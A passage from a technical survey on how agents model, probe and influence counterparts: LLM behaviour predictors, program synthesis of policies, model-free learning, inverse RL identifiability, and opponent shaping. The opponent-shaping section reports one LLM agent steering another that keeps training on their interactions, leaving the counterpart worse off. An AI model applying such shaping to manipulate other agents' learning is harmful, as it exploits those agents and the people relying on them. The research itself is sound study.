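The study compares the method with four baselines on four tasks. The baselines include passive observation, random probing and other rewards for curiosity. The model trained on the prober's data predicted the counterpart's actions in new situations better than the baselines did. The study reports these accuracies only as curves, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the advantage. The learned models also improved performance when used in collaboration and competition.

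The latent vector can change without the predictor improving. An erratic counterpart could keep the vector changing, and so keep rewarding the prober, without becoming more predictable. The probing reward also doesn't depend on whether the new behaviour matters to the learner's decisions. The method assumes that the counterpart's reactions to a probe show how it would behave anyway. A counterpart that realises what the prober is doing could fake its reactions, and the imitation model would learn the faked behaviour.

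### Language models as predictors

Researchers have since learned from populations using far larger collections of behaviour. For example, Binz and colleagues built Centaur by further training the language model Llama 3.1 on data from 160 psychology experiments. According to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), Centaur matched human behaviour better than the original Llama or existing cognitive models, even in some tasks not in its training data.

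It is less clear how well such predictors work in new situations. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen language models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters on 10.7 million choices from experiments. For new participants in familiar experiments, models with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters did as well as one with 70 billion. The larger models did clearly better on tasks with an unfamiliar structure. Oh and Gobet think the kinds of experiment in the training data limit the small models' scope.

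*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) found something similar within single studies. Training a model on some of a study's conditions improved its estimates of responses under the other conditions by 71%, compared with the same model before that training. Transfer to outcomes the training data had not measured tended to be weaker. As the payment example would suggest, predicting new people's answers to familiar questions is easier than predicting answers to new questions.

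A learner usually wants to predict one particular counterpart. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) trains a language model to predict a person's choices in one task from a transcript of their behaviour in another. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, tried to predict unfamiliar AI negotiators from at most 16 earlier games. Players bargained over a price or how to split a sum of money, and attached messages to their offers. The training data came from 13 language models playing under identical instructions. The test agents were 91 programs from a student competition, which used the same model family but differed in their prompts, rules and control logic.

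The predictor represents each decision as a row in a table, containing the offers so far, a summary of the dialogue, and an unusual feature, the hidden state of a small language model. This model processes the game as if to predict the decision, but the method discards its answer and keeps only the hidden state, the internal numbers that produce the answer. A model for tabular data then predicts the decision using up to 3,000 decisions by the training agents and the few games played by the agent in question.

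Shapira and colleagues used AUC to score forecasts of whether an agent would accept an offer. AUC is the probability that the predictor ranks a random accepted offer above a random rejected one, so guessing scores 0.5. With 16 earlier games, the full method reached 0.83 in bargaining over a sum and 0.85 in negotiating a price. Without the hidden state, it reached 0.79 and 0.80. Asking a much larger language model directly, with the same 16 games in its prompt, gave 0.77 and 0.79. For forecasting the next offer in bargaining, direct prompting was worse than always guessing the average.

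The comparison with direct prompting isn't quite fair, because the prompted model never saw the 3,000 decisions by other agents. But it does suggest that being able to follow a negotiation doesn't by itself make a language model good at learning an individual's habits. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) similarly found that language models more readily showed an ability to use information they were given about an opponent than an ability to infer it from play. Shapira and colleagues also measured only forecasts, and no agent used them to choose its offers.

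### Behaviour written as a program

A predictor can also be a short program, which people can read and run in situations that aren't in the data. Albrecht and Stone describe early work, from 1998, that modelled another agent as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of internal states and rules for moving between them. But finding the right automaton is NP-complete, which means no known method does it efficiently in every case.

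Language models can avoid searching through every possible program by proposing plausible ones. Jha and colleagues used this approach in ROTE. A language model takes a record of the counterpart's behaviour and writes many candidate Python programs that might explain it. ROTE then weights the programs by Bayes' rule. Each program gives most of the probability to one action and splits the rest evenly among the others. If the chosen action gets 90% and there are five alternatives, ten observations raise the weight of a program that matches all ten by a factor of about 91,000 relative to one that matches seven.

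Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world where agents move coloured blocks or patrol, and in a household simulator where language-model agents do chores. The table shows the share of correct predictions for each method, using its best language model and settings. AutoToM infers an agent's goals and beliefs, then assumes the agent plans accordingly.

| Behaviour to predict | ROTE | Asking a language model directly | AutoToM |
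|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents in the grid world, several steps ahead | 52% | 34% | 20% |
| People in the grid world, several steps ahead | 33% | 18% | 16% |
| Agents in the household simulator, next action | 54% | 33% | 5% |

ROTE also beat behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy actions. The AutoToM results are weak evidence about goal inference in general. AutoToM scored zero with two of the three language models, whereas random guessing among the six grid-world actions would be right one time in six, so something other than its assumptions about goals probably went wrong. ROTE also had an advantage on the human data, because the participants were acting out their own interpretations of ten scripts the researchers had written.

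Twenty-five other people made the same kind of predictions and were about as accurate as ROTE overall. ROTE did better on some repetitive routines, such as walking up and down, while people did better when the person they were watching had a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. This fits the usual practice of using response prediction for routines and reward inference for goal-directed behaviour.

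A reward isn't the only description of behaviour that carries over to new surroundings. A rule such as "follow the wall clockwise" applies in any room. After watching a scripted agent for 20 steps, ROTE predicted the agent's next ten actions in a different grid without revising its programs. Its accuracy fell, but it still beat the other methods. However, a program that describes a patrol wouldn't show what the agent would accept in exchange for stopping.

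In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) tested the value of both probing and the recovered program. They asked twelve language models to reconstruct 75 hidden game-playing programs, across five games, from their behaviour. The models watched each target program play against various opponents and could also write their own opponents as probes. Starting from a simple program for each game, the models closed 34% to 72% of the distance to the target's behaviour.

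Probing helped less than one might expect. It reduced DeepSeek v4 Pro's average distance from 0.26 to 0.20, where zero is a perfect match, but GPT-5's only from 0.16 to 0.15. It made almost no difference to two smaller models, and in one game GPT-5.4-mini did considerably worse with probes. Rahmani and colleagues attribute the differences to how the models designed their probes. GPT-5 wrote opponents that survived long enough to draw out varied behaviour, while GPT-5.4-mini often submitted one that stood still. Watching was also a strong alternative, because each round provided 20 new games against different opponents. The targets were fixed programs that did not adapt to probes or hide anything.

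These distances come from games against the same pool of opponents, so they don't show whether a reconstruction remains useful once the learner changes its play to exploit it. Rahmani and colleagues tested this by having language models write counter-strategies over five rounds. Models given the reconstructed program won more often than models that knew only the rules, and models given the target's true code won more often still. The weaker models gained the most. The stronger ones found good counter-strategies in the later rounds even without a description of the target, which removed much of the advantage of having one.

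## Learning what to do without modelling the counterpart

A learner can find good actions with or without a model of its counterpart. Model-free learning relies on the rewards the learner receives and assumes nothing about why the counterpart responds as it does, so it avoids errors caused by a wrong model.

Learning without a model of the counterpart is most attractive when the counterpart's responses are complicated. Another driver's reaction to a merge is a path of positions and speeds, and a predictor has to forecast all of it, including the parts that don't affect the learner. Perrault and colleagues found that training a model of an attacker to improve the defender's payoff could beat training it for accuracy. Model-free learning goes further and fits only the payoff.

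*The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Tu and Recht, 2018) describes a common rule of thumb that model-free methods need more data but usually perform better in the end, because they aren't limited by errors in a model. With the counterpart that ignores payments below 0.4, for example, a learner that only averages its earnings at each payment eventually settles on 0.4 and earns about twice as much as the reward learner did.

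### What the averages contain

The number that a model-free learner estimates for each of its actions a is

V(a) = Σ_b P(b | a) R_L(a, b)

where R_L is the learner's own reward. The counterpart's preferences affect V(a) through the response probabilities P(b | a), and that is the only sense in which the learner learns them. It stores the sum, in which the counterpart's preferences are mixed up with its own.

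This matters when the learner's own reward changes. Suppose a model-free learner has found that 0.33 is the best payment for the ordinary quantal counterpart, and B then becomes worth 2 to the learner instead of 1. A learner that had inferred the counterpart's gap would recalculate and offer just under 0.6. The model-free learner's averages are all out of date, even though the counterpart hasn't changed. Until it retries the payments, it will probably stay near 0.33 and earn about 1.05 per round instead of 1.17.

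The averages can also be the same for different counterparts. Merging works equally well in front of a driver who yields out of courtesy and one who yields because their exit is coming up, but the two may behave differently at the next junction.

### Exploring without a model

The simplest way to explore is at random. In most rounds the learner offers the payment with the highest average earnings so far, and in the rest, say one in ten, it picks any payment at random. With the ordinary counterpart and eleven payments from 0 to 1, the best payment is 0.3, which earns 0.42, while a random payment earns 0.29 on average. Exploring in one round out of ten therefore lowers average earnings by about 0.013 per round for as long as it continues. Some of this exploration is wasted because the learner keeps returning to a payment of 1, which can never earn it anything.

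Upper-confidence-bound search (UCB) explores where the learner is still uncertain. Each commitment gets a score,

score(a) = average(a) + √(2 ln t / n(a))

where t is the number of rounds so far and n(a) is how often the learner has tried a. The learner picks the highest score, observes its earnings, updates the average and repeats. Suppose that after 100 rounds a payment of 0.3 has averaged 0.42 over 50 tries, and a payment of 0.6 has averaged 0.33 over 5. Their bonuses are 0.43 and 1.36, so the learner prefers 0.6 for now. The bonus shrinks with more tries, and the learner then returns to 0.6 less and less often. The method relies on each average staying put, so the counterpart has to keep responding to a given payment in the same way.

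Policy gradients work differently. The learner draws its payment p from a bell curve with centre μ and spread σ, and after each round moves the centre:

μ ← μ + η (r − c)(p − μ)/σ²

Here r is what the learner earned, η is a small step size, and c is a *baseline*, an estimate of what the learner normally earns. If the learner tries an unusually high payment and earns more than normal, the centre moves up.

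Suppose μ and σ are both 0.1, the baseline is 0.36, and the learner draws a payment of 0.2. If the counterpart takes B, the learner earns 0.8 and the term multiplying η is +4.4. If the counterpart takes A, the learner earns nothing and the term is −3.6. The two choices are equally likely at this payment, so the average is +0.4, which is in the right direction but only about a tenth the size of either value. The learner therefore needs small steps and many rounds. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a popular version that researchers have also tried in driving and Minecraft, limits how far each update can move the policy.

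Policy gradients can also get stuck at a payment that isn't the best one. With the counterpart that ignores payments below 0.4, earnings fall from 0.31 at no payment to 0.22 at 0.3, then jump to 0.41 at 0.4. A learner that starts near 0.1 with a small spread finds that lower payments earn more and moves to zero. It has no model of the counterpart, but it reaches the best payment only if the slope leads there. Trying every payment on the list avoids this problem but takes longer.

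### Why unrelated commitments are expensive

Suppose the learner has K possible commitments, and the results of one reveal nothing about the others. If earnings lie between 0 and 1, their standard deviation is at most 1/2. The difference between two averages, each from n rounds, then has a standard error of at most √(1/(2n)). For a difference of ε to be two standard errors, the learner needs n = 2/ε² rounds at each commitment, or

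2K/ε² rounds in total.

With 11 payments and ε = 0.05, this is 800 rounds at each payment and 8,800 in total. Halving ε quadruples the total. Guarding against chance results across many commitments adds a logarithmic factor. The learner can drop obviously bad commitments early, but that doesn't help in the worst case, where one commitment is better by ε than all the others, which are equally good. If the learner can put separate payments on three different actions, it has 11³ = 1,331 combinations to test, which takes more than a million rounds.

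In the payment example, payments of 0.2 and 0.3 earn 0.400 and 0.419. It takes about 3,000 rounds at each payment to tell these earnings apart. The reward learner needed only about 30 observations to choose a payment within 0.005 of the best, because it was given λ and the shape of the response curve.

Having to learn the follower's preferences from noisy rewards makes the problem harder, because the learner can fail to tell which of two nearly tied actions the follower prefers. Bai, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games*, study a learner that chooses both players' actions and sees a noisy sample of both players' rewards. With A leader actions and B follower actions, it needs on the order of AB/ε² samples. But for any number of samples, there is a game with two actions per player in which such a near-tie causes the learner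 to lose at least half the reward range with probability at least 1/3.

A model-free leader facing a real follower doesn't have to work out which action the follower prefers. If the follower knows its own reward and responds consistently, the leader's average rewards already reflect that preference, and on the order of A/ε² rounds are enough. This is an advantage over estimating the follower's reward first, at least when the leader has few commitments to choose from.

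For longer lists, the learner needs some structure that lets it use the result of one commitment to estimate the results of others. If earnings are a linear function of d known features of the commitment, it needs on the order of d²/ε² rounds, however many commitments there are. If earnings vary smoothly with the payment, the learner could also pool results from similar payments. But the learner's earnings depend on the counterpart's responses, so any assumption about how earnings vary is partly an assumption about the counterpart.

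### When the model is correct

Tu and Recht measured how much a model can save on the linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control engineering. The next state is a linear function of the current state x and the control input u, plus noise:

x_(t+1) = F x_t + G u_t + noise

The state has n numbers and the input has d. The problem includes no counterpart, though F and G could incorporate one that responds linearly. The learner doesn't know F or G and has N trials of T steps each to find a controller that keeps the state near zero.

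The model-based method applies random inputs, estimates F and G by least squares, and computes the best controller as if the estimates were exact. The model-free method adjusts the controller directly by policy gradient. For a simple family of systems, Tu and Recht derived how far each controller's performance falls short of the optimum when N is large. The last column gives the ratio for one example, ignoring constants.

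| Method | Excess cost after N trials | Relative to the fitted model, if n = 10, d = 5, T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | at most order nd/N | 1 |
| Policy gradient, best baseline | at least order d²n/N | 5 |
| Policy gradient, common baseline | at least order Tdn²/N | 1,000 |
| Policy gradient, effectively no baseline | at least order T²dn³/N | 1,000,000 |

They also proved that no method can improve on order nd/N across this family. The comparison favours policy gradients, because the analysis supplies the two better baselines exactly, whereas a real learner would have to estimate them from data. The model-based method does better because it uses the whole state at every step, while the policy gradient learns from the same trials mainly through their total costs, which are a much noisier signal.

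The result supports only the first half of the rule of thumb. The true system and the model are both linear, so the analysis can't show what happens when the model is wrong. The fitted model also contains no reward except the learner's own, so it is closer to response prediction than to reward inference. The size of the gap also depends on the problem. For tasks with finitely many states and actions, the best bounds that Tu and Recht cite grow at the same rate for both approaches as the number of states and actions increases, and differ only in how they depend on the number of steps. They also cite a family of tasks in which every method that is model-free under one formal definition needs exponentially many samples as the number of steps grows, while a model-based method does not.

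### A follower that knows everything

A highly competent counterpart can make learning harder. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) analyses a leader and follower who share the same reward. The follower knows the reward function and always gives the best response to the leader's current action. The leader doesn't know the function, but after each round it observes a noisy reward and the follower's response, which may also be noisy. A purely model-free learner wouldn't need all of this information.

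The reward is linear in d features. If the leader controlled both actions, this would be the ordinary linear problem, with a cost on the order of d²/ε² rounds. With the follower in control of its own action, the cost in the worst case is at least on the order of

(1/ε)^((d−2)/2)

For d = 22 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the two figures are about 48,000 and ten billion.

In the hard case, the leader chooses a vector a, and the best choice is a hidden direction θ. The follower chooses a number b between 0 and 1, which is how far it overrides the leader with a safe fallback worth 1 − Δ. The shared reward is

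(1 − b) θ·a + b (1 − Δ)

Unless a is already close to θ, the follower does best by taking over completely, with b = 1. The leader then gets the same reward, 1 − Δ, and sees the same response for every action far from θ, so it can't tell which way to move until it happens to land near θ. In many dimensions, that region is a tiny part of the action space. Zhao and colleagues call this the "curse of expertise". They compare it to a car that changes lanes aggressively while everyone around it brakes or swerves in time, so that its mistakes look as harmless as careful driving.

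A model of the follower wouldn't help the leader here, because the responses carry no information about θ either, so the result doesn't count against model-free learning in particular. Zhao and colleagues match the exponential growth with an upper bound of order (1/ε)^(d+2) rounds for a leader that ignores the responses.

In the easy cases, seeing the follower's responses greatly reduces the number of rounds the leader needs. In one, the reward is θ·(a + b) and all actions are vectors of length one, so the follower always plays θ and the leader can copy it. If the leader sees the response without noise, one round is enough. With noise, it needs on the order of d/ε rounds, compared with d²/ε² if it ignores the responses. In another case, the follower's response points towards the leader's best action but isn't identical to it. If the two are close enough, the leader can restrict its search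 to a region where the reward is linear, which reduces the number of rounds from exponential to d²/ε².

These savings come from knowing how the follower's response relates to the shared reward. Zhao and colleagues' version of UCB keeps a set of candidate reward functions and discards those that don't fit the observed responses, which is reward inference. A leader that recorded only its own rewards would get none of these savings.

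They also give an example in which one action would reveal θ in a single round but could never earn the maximum reward. UCB only picks actions that might be the best, so it never tries this one and has to do the exponential search instead.

### Shaping a counterpart that learns

The assumption that each commitment has a fixed average payoff fails when the counterpart is also learning. But the learner can exploit this, because its current actions affect what the counterpart will do later. Methods for doing so are called *opponent shaping*.

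An early method, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, 2018), uses a detailed model of the counterpart. Let φ_L and φ_C be the numbers that define the two policies. An ordinary "naive" learner changes its own policy to improve its reward as if the other policy were fixed. LOLA instead improves

R_L(φ_L, φ_C + Δφ_C)

where Δφ_C is the update that it expects the counterpart to make. To compute this, it needs the counterpart's reward and learning rule. It also needs second derivatives, which are noisy when the learner estimates them from samples, and it looks only one update ahead.

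Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, used trial and error in a larger game instead of a model of the counterpart. Each step of the larger game is a whole episode of the original. At each step, their learner, M-FOS, chooses a policy for the next episode, plays it and collects the episode's total reward. The counterpart then updates its policy. After 100 episodes the run ends, the counterpart starts afresh, and M-FOS adjusts its rule for choosing policies to increase its total reward over a whole run. A policy that does badly in one episode can therefore be worthwhile if it changes the counterpart's policy in a way that increases M-FOS's reward in later episodes.

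M-FOS needs neither the counterpart's reward nor its learning rule. In the simple games, however, it takes as input the exact policy that the counterpart played in the previous episode, which a real counterpart would rarely reveal. In the Coin Game, where two players collect coins on a small grid, its input is only the record of play.

The main test was the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Each player scores −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 0 and the other player −3. The table gives average scores.

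| Learner | Counterpart | Learner's score | Counterpart's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS | Naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Against the naive counterpart, M-FOS starts with tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move, until the counterpart mostly cooperates. It then alternates between outright defection and a policy that still makes some cooperation worthwhile. The counterpart updates too slowly to keep up and ends with less than the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting.

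M-FOS doesn't depend entirely on slow counterparts, since it still scored −0.71 against one that saw its next policy and computed the best response. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with both PPO and a genetic algorithm and reported the better result. The result against LOLA is more fragile, because with PPO, M-FOS and LOLA scored −1.03 and −1.02, which is roughly mutual cooperation.

The amount of training is a bigger obstacle. Each training batch for these games contained 4,096 runs of 100 episodes, or about 410,000 episodes, against counterparts that started afresh in every run. A negotiator or driver meets a particular counterpart once, so it would have to train beforehand against stand-ins and rely on the real counterpart learning in a similar way.

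In *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, Fung, Wan and colleagues (2024) derived a bound on how much experience opponent shaping needs. They put the possible policies on a grid, so the larger game has finitely many states, each a pair of policies. The bound grows exponentially with the number of players and with the number of states multiplied by the number of actions in the original game. With a grid spacing of 0.1, their formula gives about 2.8 million pairs of policies for matching pennies, in which each player picks heads or tails once. For a prisoner's dilemma in which players remember only the last round, it gives about 10³⁹.

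This is an upper bound, so that much experience is enough for shaping but may not be necessary. M-FOS managed the prisoner's dilemma with far less. The method Fung and colleagues analysed is also not fully model-free, since its learner estimates how the larger game moves from one state to the next. They tested a simplified version on matching pennies, where, in theory, each extra step of remembered history multiplies the experience needed by 16. The results roughly agreed, but memory limits kept them from testing any of the more complex games in the M-FOS study.

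Larger games have so far needed different training methods. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) replaced M-FOS's two-level design with Shaper, a single neural network whose memory lasts from one episode to the next. In a grid-world version of the prisoner's dilemma, Shaper earned 22.4 per episode and its naive counterpart earned 21.5. M-FOS earned 15.5 when trained with an evolutionary method and 7.4 with reinforcement learning. Shaping made both players better off than a pair of naive learners, who earned about 5.6 to 7. Khan and colleagues also found the Coin Game to be a poor test, because a simple agent without memory did better in it than Shaper.

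Shaping also works on small language models that learn as they play. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained two copies of Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters, in repeated games. The counterpart updated its weights after every episode of 20 rounds, and the shaper only after five episodes. The shaper's prompt contained the last pair of moves and a running count of earlier outcomes. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual defection gives each player 1 point, two naive learners scored 1.00 each, while the shaper scored 3.96 and its counterpart 0.10. Giving a naive learner a similar summary of the current episode did not produce this effect.

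In the stag hunt, where both players do best if they coordinate, the shaper raised both players' earnings from 1.30 to 3.96. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only this one model, in games with two moves per player, and the players did not converse. The counterpart kept training on the shaper's moves throughout, so the risk applies most directly to language models whose developers keep training them on their interactions with other agents.

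## What observed responses leave undetermined about a reward

Many different rewards lead to the same behaviour, so a learner can't work out its counterpart's reward even after watching long enough to know exactly how often the counterpart takes each action in each situation. Some of this ambiguity remains even when the learner knows the choice model, which describes how the counterpart's choices depend on its reward, and far more remains when it doesn't. Whether the ambiguity matters depends on how the learner will use the reward.

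### Amounts that no response reveals

Two drivers differ in how they feel about the learner's car merging in front of them.

| Learner | Driver | Resentful driver's reward | Easygoing driver's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges | Slows down | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Merges | Keeps speed | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Waits | Slows down | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Waits | Keeps speed | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the learner merges, both drivers get 0.2 more reward from slowing down than from keeping their speed. If it waits, they get 0.2 more from keeping their speed. With λ = 4, each driver takes the preferred action 69% of the time, so the learner can't tell them apart by their responses. But the resentful driver wants the learner to wait, and the easygoing driver wants it to merge.

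The two rewards differ by an amount c(a) that depends only on the learner's action a. In the quantal response formula, this amount multiplies the top and the bottom by the same factor, exp(λ c(a)), which cancels. A best-responding driver isn't affected either, because all of its options improve equally. Two rewards R and R′ are *strategically equivalent* if, for every learner action a and every pair of counterpart actions b and b′,

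R(a, b) − R(a, b′) = R′(a, b) − R′(a, b′)

A learner that knows λ can recover the difference in a quantal counterpart's reward between any two responses b and b′ to the same action a, since it equals ln(P(b | a) / P(b′ | a)) / λ. It can't recover anything else about the reward from these responses. From a best-responding counterpart, it learns only which response is best, unless it offers payments to find out by how much.

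This hardly matters for a learner pursuing its own goals, because strategically equivalent rewards predict the same responses to any action it takes. It matters a great deal if the learner is meant to be considerate, or to estimate how much the driver would give up to stop it merging. Such a learner needs to see the driver make a choice that affects whether the learner merges, such as waving it in.

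### Rewards now and rewards later

In a sequential task, the counterpart's actions affect both its immediate reward and where it ends up, and the learner sees only the combined effect. Suppose a driver takes the coast road to the harbour 69% of the time and the inland road to the market otherwise, and the trip ends on arrival. With λ = 4, the harbour trip is worth 0.2 more in total than the market trip. This could be because the driver enjoys the coast road or because the driver prefers the harbour.

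*Potential shaping* is the general way of moving reward between the present and the future. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, and change the reward for going from s to s′ by action b to

R′(s, b, s′) = R(s, b, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. When the counterpart adds up its discounted rewards along a path, the amount added on entering each state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and nothing the counterpart does afterwards can change that.

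Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward that fits a given policy. Their counterpart likes some randomness in its own choices, which leads to a quantal response in each state. Suppose the learner knows the counterpart's policy π, the discount factor, λ and the transition probabilities T(s′ | s, b). For any function v whatsoever, exactly one reward produces this policy and makes v(s) the total that the counterpart expects from state s onwards:

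R(s, b) = (1/λ) ln π(b | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, b) v(s′)

The *feasible reward set* contains all the rewards that fit the observed behaviour. In a task with 100 states and five actions, a reward consists of 500 numbers. The policy provides only 400 independent numbers, because the five probabilities in each state must add up to one. The remaining 100 are the values of v, which the learner is free to choose.

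A change in the environment can reduce this freedom. Suppose roadworks swap the destinations, so that the coast road now leads to the market. A driver who cares only about the road will still take the coast road 69% of the time, and one who cares only about the harbour will take it 31% of the time. If the driver takes it 60% of the time, the difference in reward between the trips is now 0.1, so the road must account for 0.15 of the original 0.2 and the destination for 0.05.

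Cao and colleagues proved that behaviour under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities, or two different discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant. Their condition for "sufficiently different" is hard to check, and Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) replaced it with a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each action b, they place the matrices I − γ₁T₁(b) and I − γ₂T₂(b) side by side, where I is the identity matrix and the subscripts refer to the two environments, and then stack the results for all the actions. With n states, the learner can identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning 2n − 1 independent columns. In the task with 100 states and five actions, the matrix has 500 rows and 200 columns, and its rank must be 199,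 one less than the number of columns, because no behaviour reveals the constant.

The theorems compare two experts who share a reward, but they apply equally to one counterpart in two environments. The learner may not have to wait for something like roadworks to change the environment. Its own policy is part of the counterpart's environment, so the learner can create a second environment by behaving differently, provided that the counterpart notices and adjusts.

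Some ambiguity remains no matter how many environments the agent is observed in. Rolland and colleagues show that the reward is never identifiable when the task includes an exogenous variable, meaning one that changes without any influence from the agent or the rest of the environment. For example, a driver can't affect the weather, so its behaviour never shows how much it likes sunshine. A learner that merges on a fixed schedule is also exogenous. The driver's behaviour can show how it feels about merging only if the learner reacts to what the driver does, because the driver then has a reason to encourage or discourage the merge.

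If the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, only the weights need to be identified, and a modified rank condition applies. Small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can still cause problems, because they can change a matrix's rank. Cao and colleagues point out that two environments that differ only slightly may identify the reward in principle but give very unstable estimates.

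Ng and Russell valued rewards because they transfer to new environments. The counterpart's actual reward does transfer, but an inferred reward does so less reliably. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that under the right quantal model, any inferred reward ranks all policies correctly in the environment where the learner collected its data. None of the standard models guarantees this after a change in the transition probabilities or the discount factor. A learner that attributed the reward entirely to the road would predict that the driver keeps taking the coast road after the swap, and might be completely wrong. However, the learner doesn't always need to identify the reward fully. Rolland and colleagues also give a condition under which any reward that fits the behaviour in two environments will produce the right policy in a third.

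### When both agents are in equilibrium

A follower sees what the learner does before it responds. If the two choose simultaneously and have already settled into an equilibrium, their behaviour may reveal much less. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the stag hunt as an example. Two hunters each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and hunting a hare alone. An observer who only ever sees both hunt the stag can conclude that neither would gain by switching to the hare alone. That is one inequality per player, and it places no limit at all on the rewards when the other player hunts hare. Both of these games fit:

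| Player 1 and player 2 hunt | Rewards in one feasible game | Rewards in another |
|---|---|---|
| Stag, stag | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stag, hare | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Hare, stag | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Hare, hare | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In an ordinary stag hunt, the best response to a partner who hunts hare is to hunt hare too. In both of these games, the best response to that partner is to hunt stag. A learner that picked either reward and then switched to hunting hare would wrongly predict that its counterpart would hunt stag, even though the reward fits everything the learner has seen.

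Freihaut and Ramponi's remedy is to assume that the players randomise, so that every combination of choices sometimes occurs. It takes a lot of randomness to ensure a unique equilibrium, though they present the assumption itself as enough. If two players earn 1 for making the same choice and 0 otherwise, there are three quantal equilibria even at λ = 4: both choose the first option 98% of the time, both choose the second 98% of the time, or both choose each option half the time.

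Randomising the learner's choices doesn't remove the ambiguity either, because a counterpart that can't see each choice responds to an average. Suppose the learner hunts stag half the time and a counterpart with λ = 4 does so 69% of the time. The counterpart's average preference for stag is then 0.2. Its preference could be 0.2 whatever the learner does, or 0.6 when the learner hunts stag and −0.2 when it hunts hare. If the learner starts hunting stag 75% of the time and the counterpart adjusts, the counterpart's share of stag stays at 69% in the first case and rises to 83% in the second. As with the roadworks, a change in the counterpart's circumstances distinguishes explanations that fit its earlier behaviour equally well.

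### Testing whether any utility fits

IRL generally assumes that the counterpart has a reward. *Adversarial Radar Inference* (Krishnamurthy, 2020) contrasts this with *revealed preference* theory, a branch of economics that tests whether a reward exists. The payment example allows a very simple version of the test. A best-responding counterpart that takes B for a payment of 0.1 must also take it for 0.3. If it chooses A at 0.3, no fixed gap can explain both choices.

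Afriat's theorem (1967) extends this idea to choices among quantities of several goods. Krishnamurthy (2025) sets it out in full in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*. In round k, the learner's probe is a list of prices α_k, and the counterpart responds by choosing quantities β_k. The counterpart has one unit of money to spend, so the total cost α_k·β_k can't exceed 1. A utility function U *rationalises* the data if, in every round, β_k gives the highest utility the counterpart could afford. U can have any form as long as more of each good is always better. Without that condition, a utility function that gave every choice the same value would rationalise any data.

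Suppose the prices of two goods are (0.1, 0.2) in the first round and (0.2, 0.1) in the second, and shoppers have a budget of 1 in each round. One shopper buys (2, 4) and then (4, 2), spending the whole budget each time. In the first round, (4, 2) would have cost only 0.8, leaving money for more, so the shopper must strictly prefer (2, 4). In the second round, (2, 4) would have cost 0.8, so the shopper must strictly prefer (4, 2). No utility function can represent both preferences. Another shopper buys (6, 2) and then (2, 6). Each bundle would have cost 1.4 in the other round, so the shopper could never afford the bundle it didn't buy, and the two choices are consistent.

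Over more rounds, a contradiction can take the form of a longer cycle, in which the shopper prefers the first bundle to the second, the second to the third, and so on back to the first. Economists call the condition that rules out such cycles the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. It is clearly necessary for a utility to exist. Afriat proved that it is also sufficient, and that it holds exactly when there are numbers u_k and positive numbers m_k such that, for every pair of rounds k and s,

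u_s ≤ u_k + m_k α_k·(β_s − β_k)

Here u_k is the utility of the bundle bought in round k, and m_k is how much a little more money would have been worth in that round. For N rounds this is a linear program with 2N unknowns and about N² constraints, which a computer solves easily. For the inconsistent shopper, u₂ would have to be below u₁ by at least 0.2m₁, and u₁ below u₂ by at least 0.2m₂, which is impossible. For the consistent shopper, setting both u's to 0 and both m's to 1 works, and the theorem then supplies a utility that fits the data:

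U(β) = min over k of { u_k + m_k α_k·(β − β_k) }

Setting u₂ to 0.3 instead works just as well, so these data don't determine which of the two bundles the shopper prefers.

Even with unlimited data, the recovered utility would only be *ordinal*, meaning it ranks bundles without measuring how much better one is than another. If U rationalises the data, so does U cubed, because the best affordable bundle stays the same. The learner can infer the size of a quantal counterpart's preferences from how often it makes the worse choice, but a perfect optimiser never does, so its choices provide no such information. The learner can still use the set of utilities that fit the data to narrow down what such a counterpart would choose at new prices.

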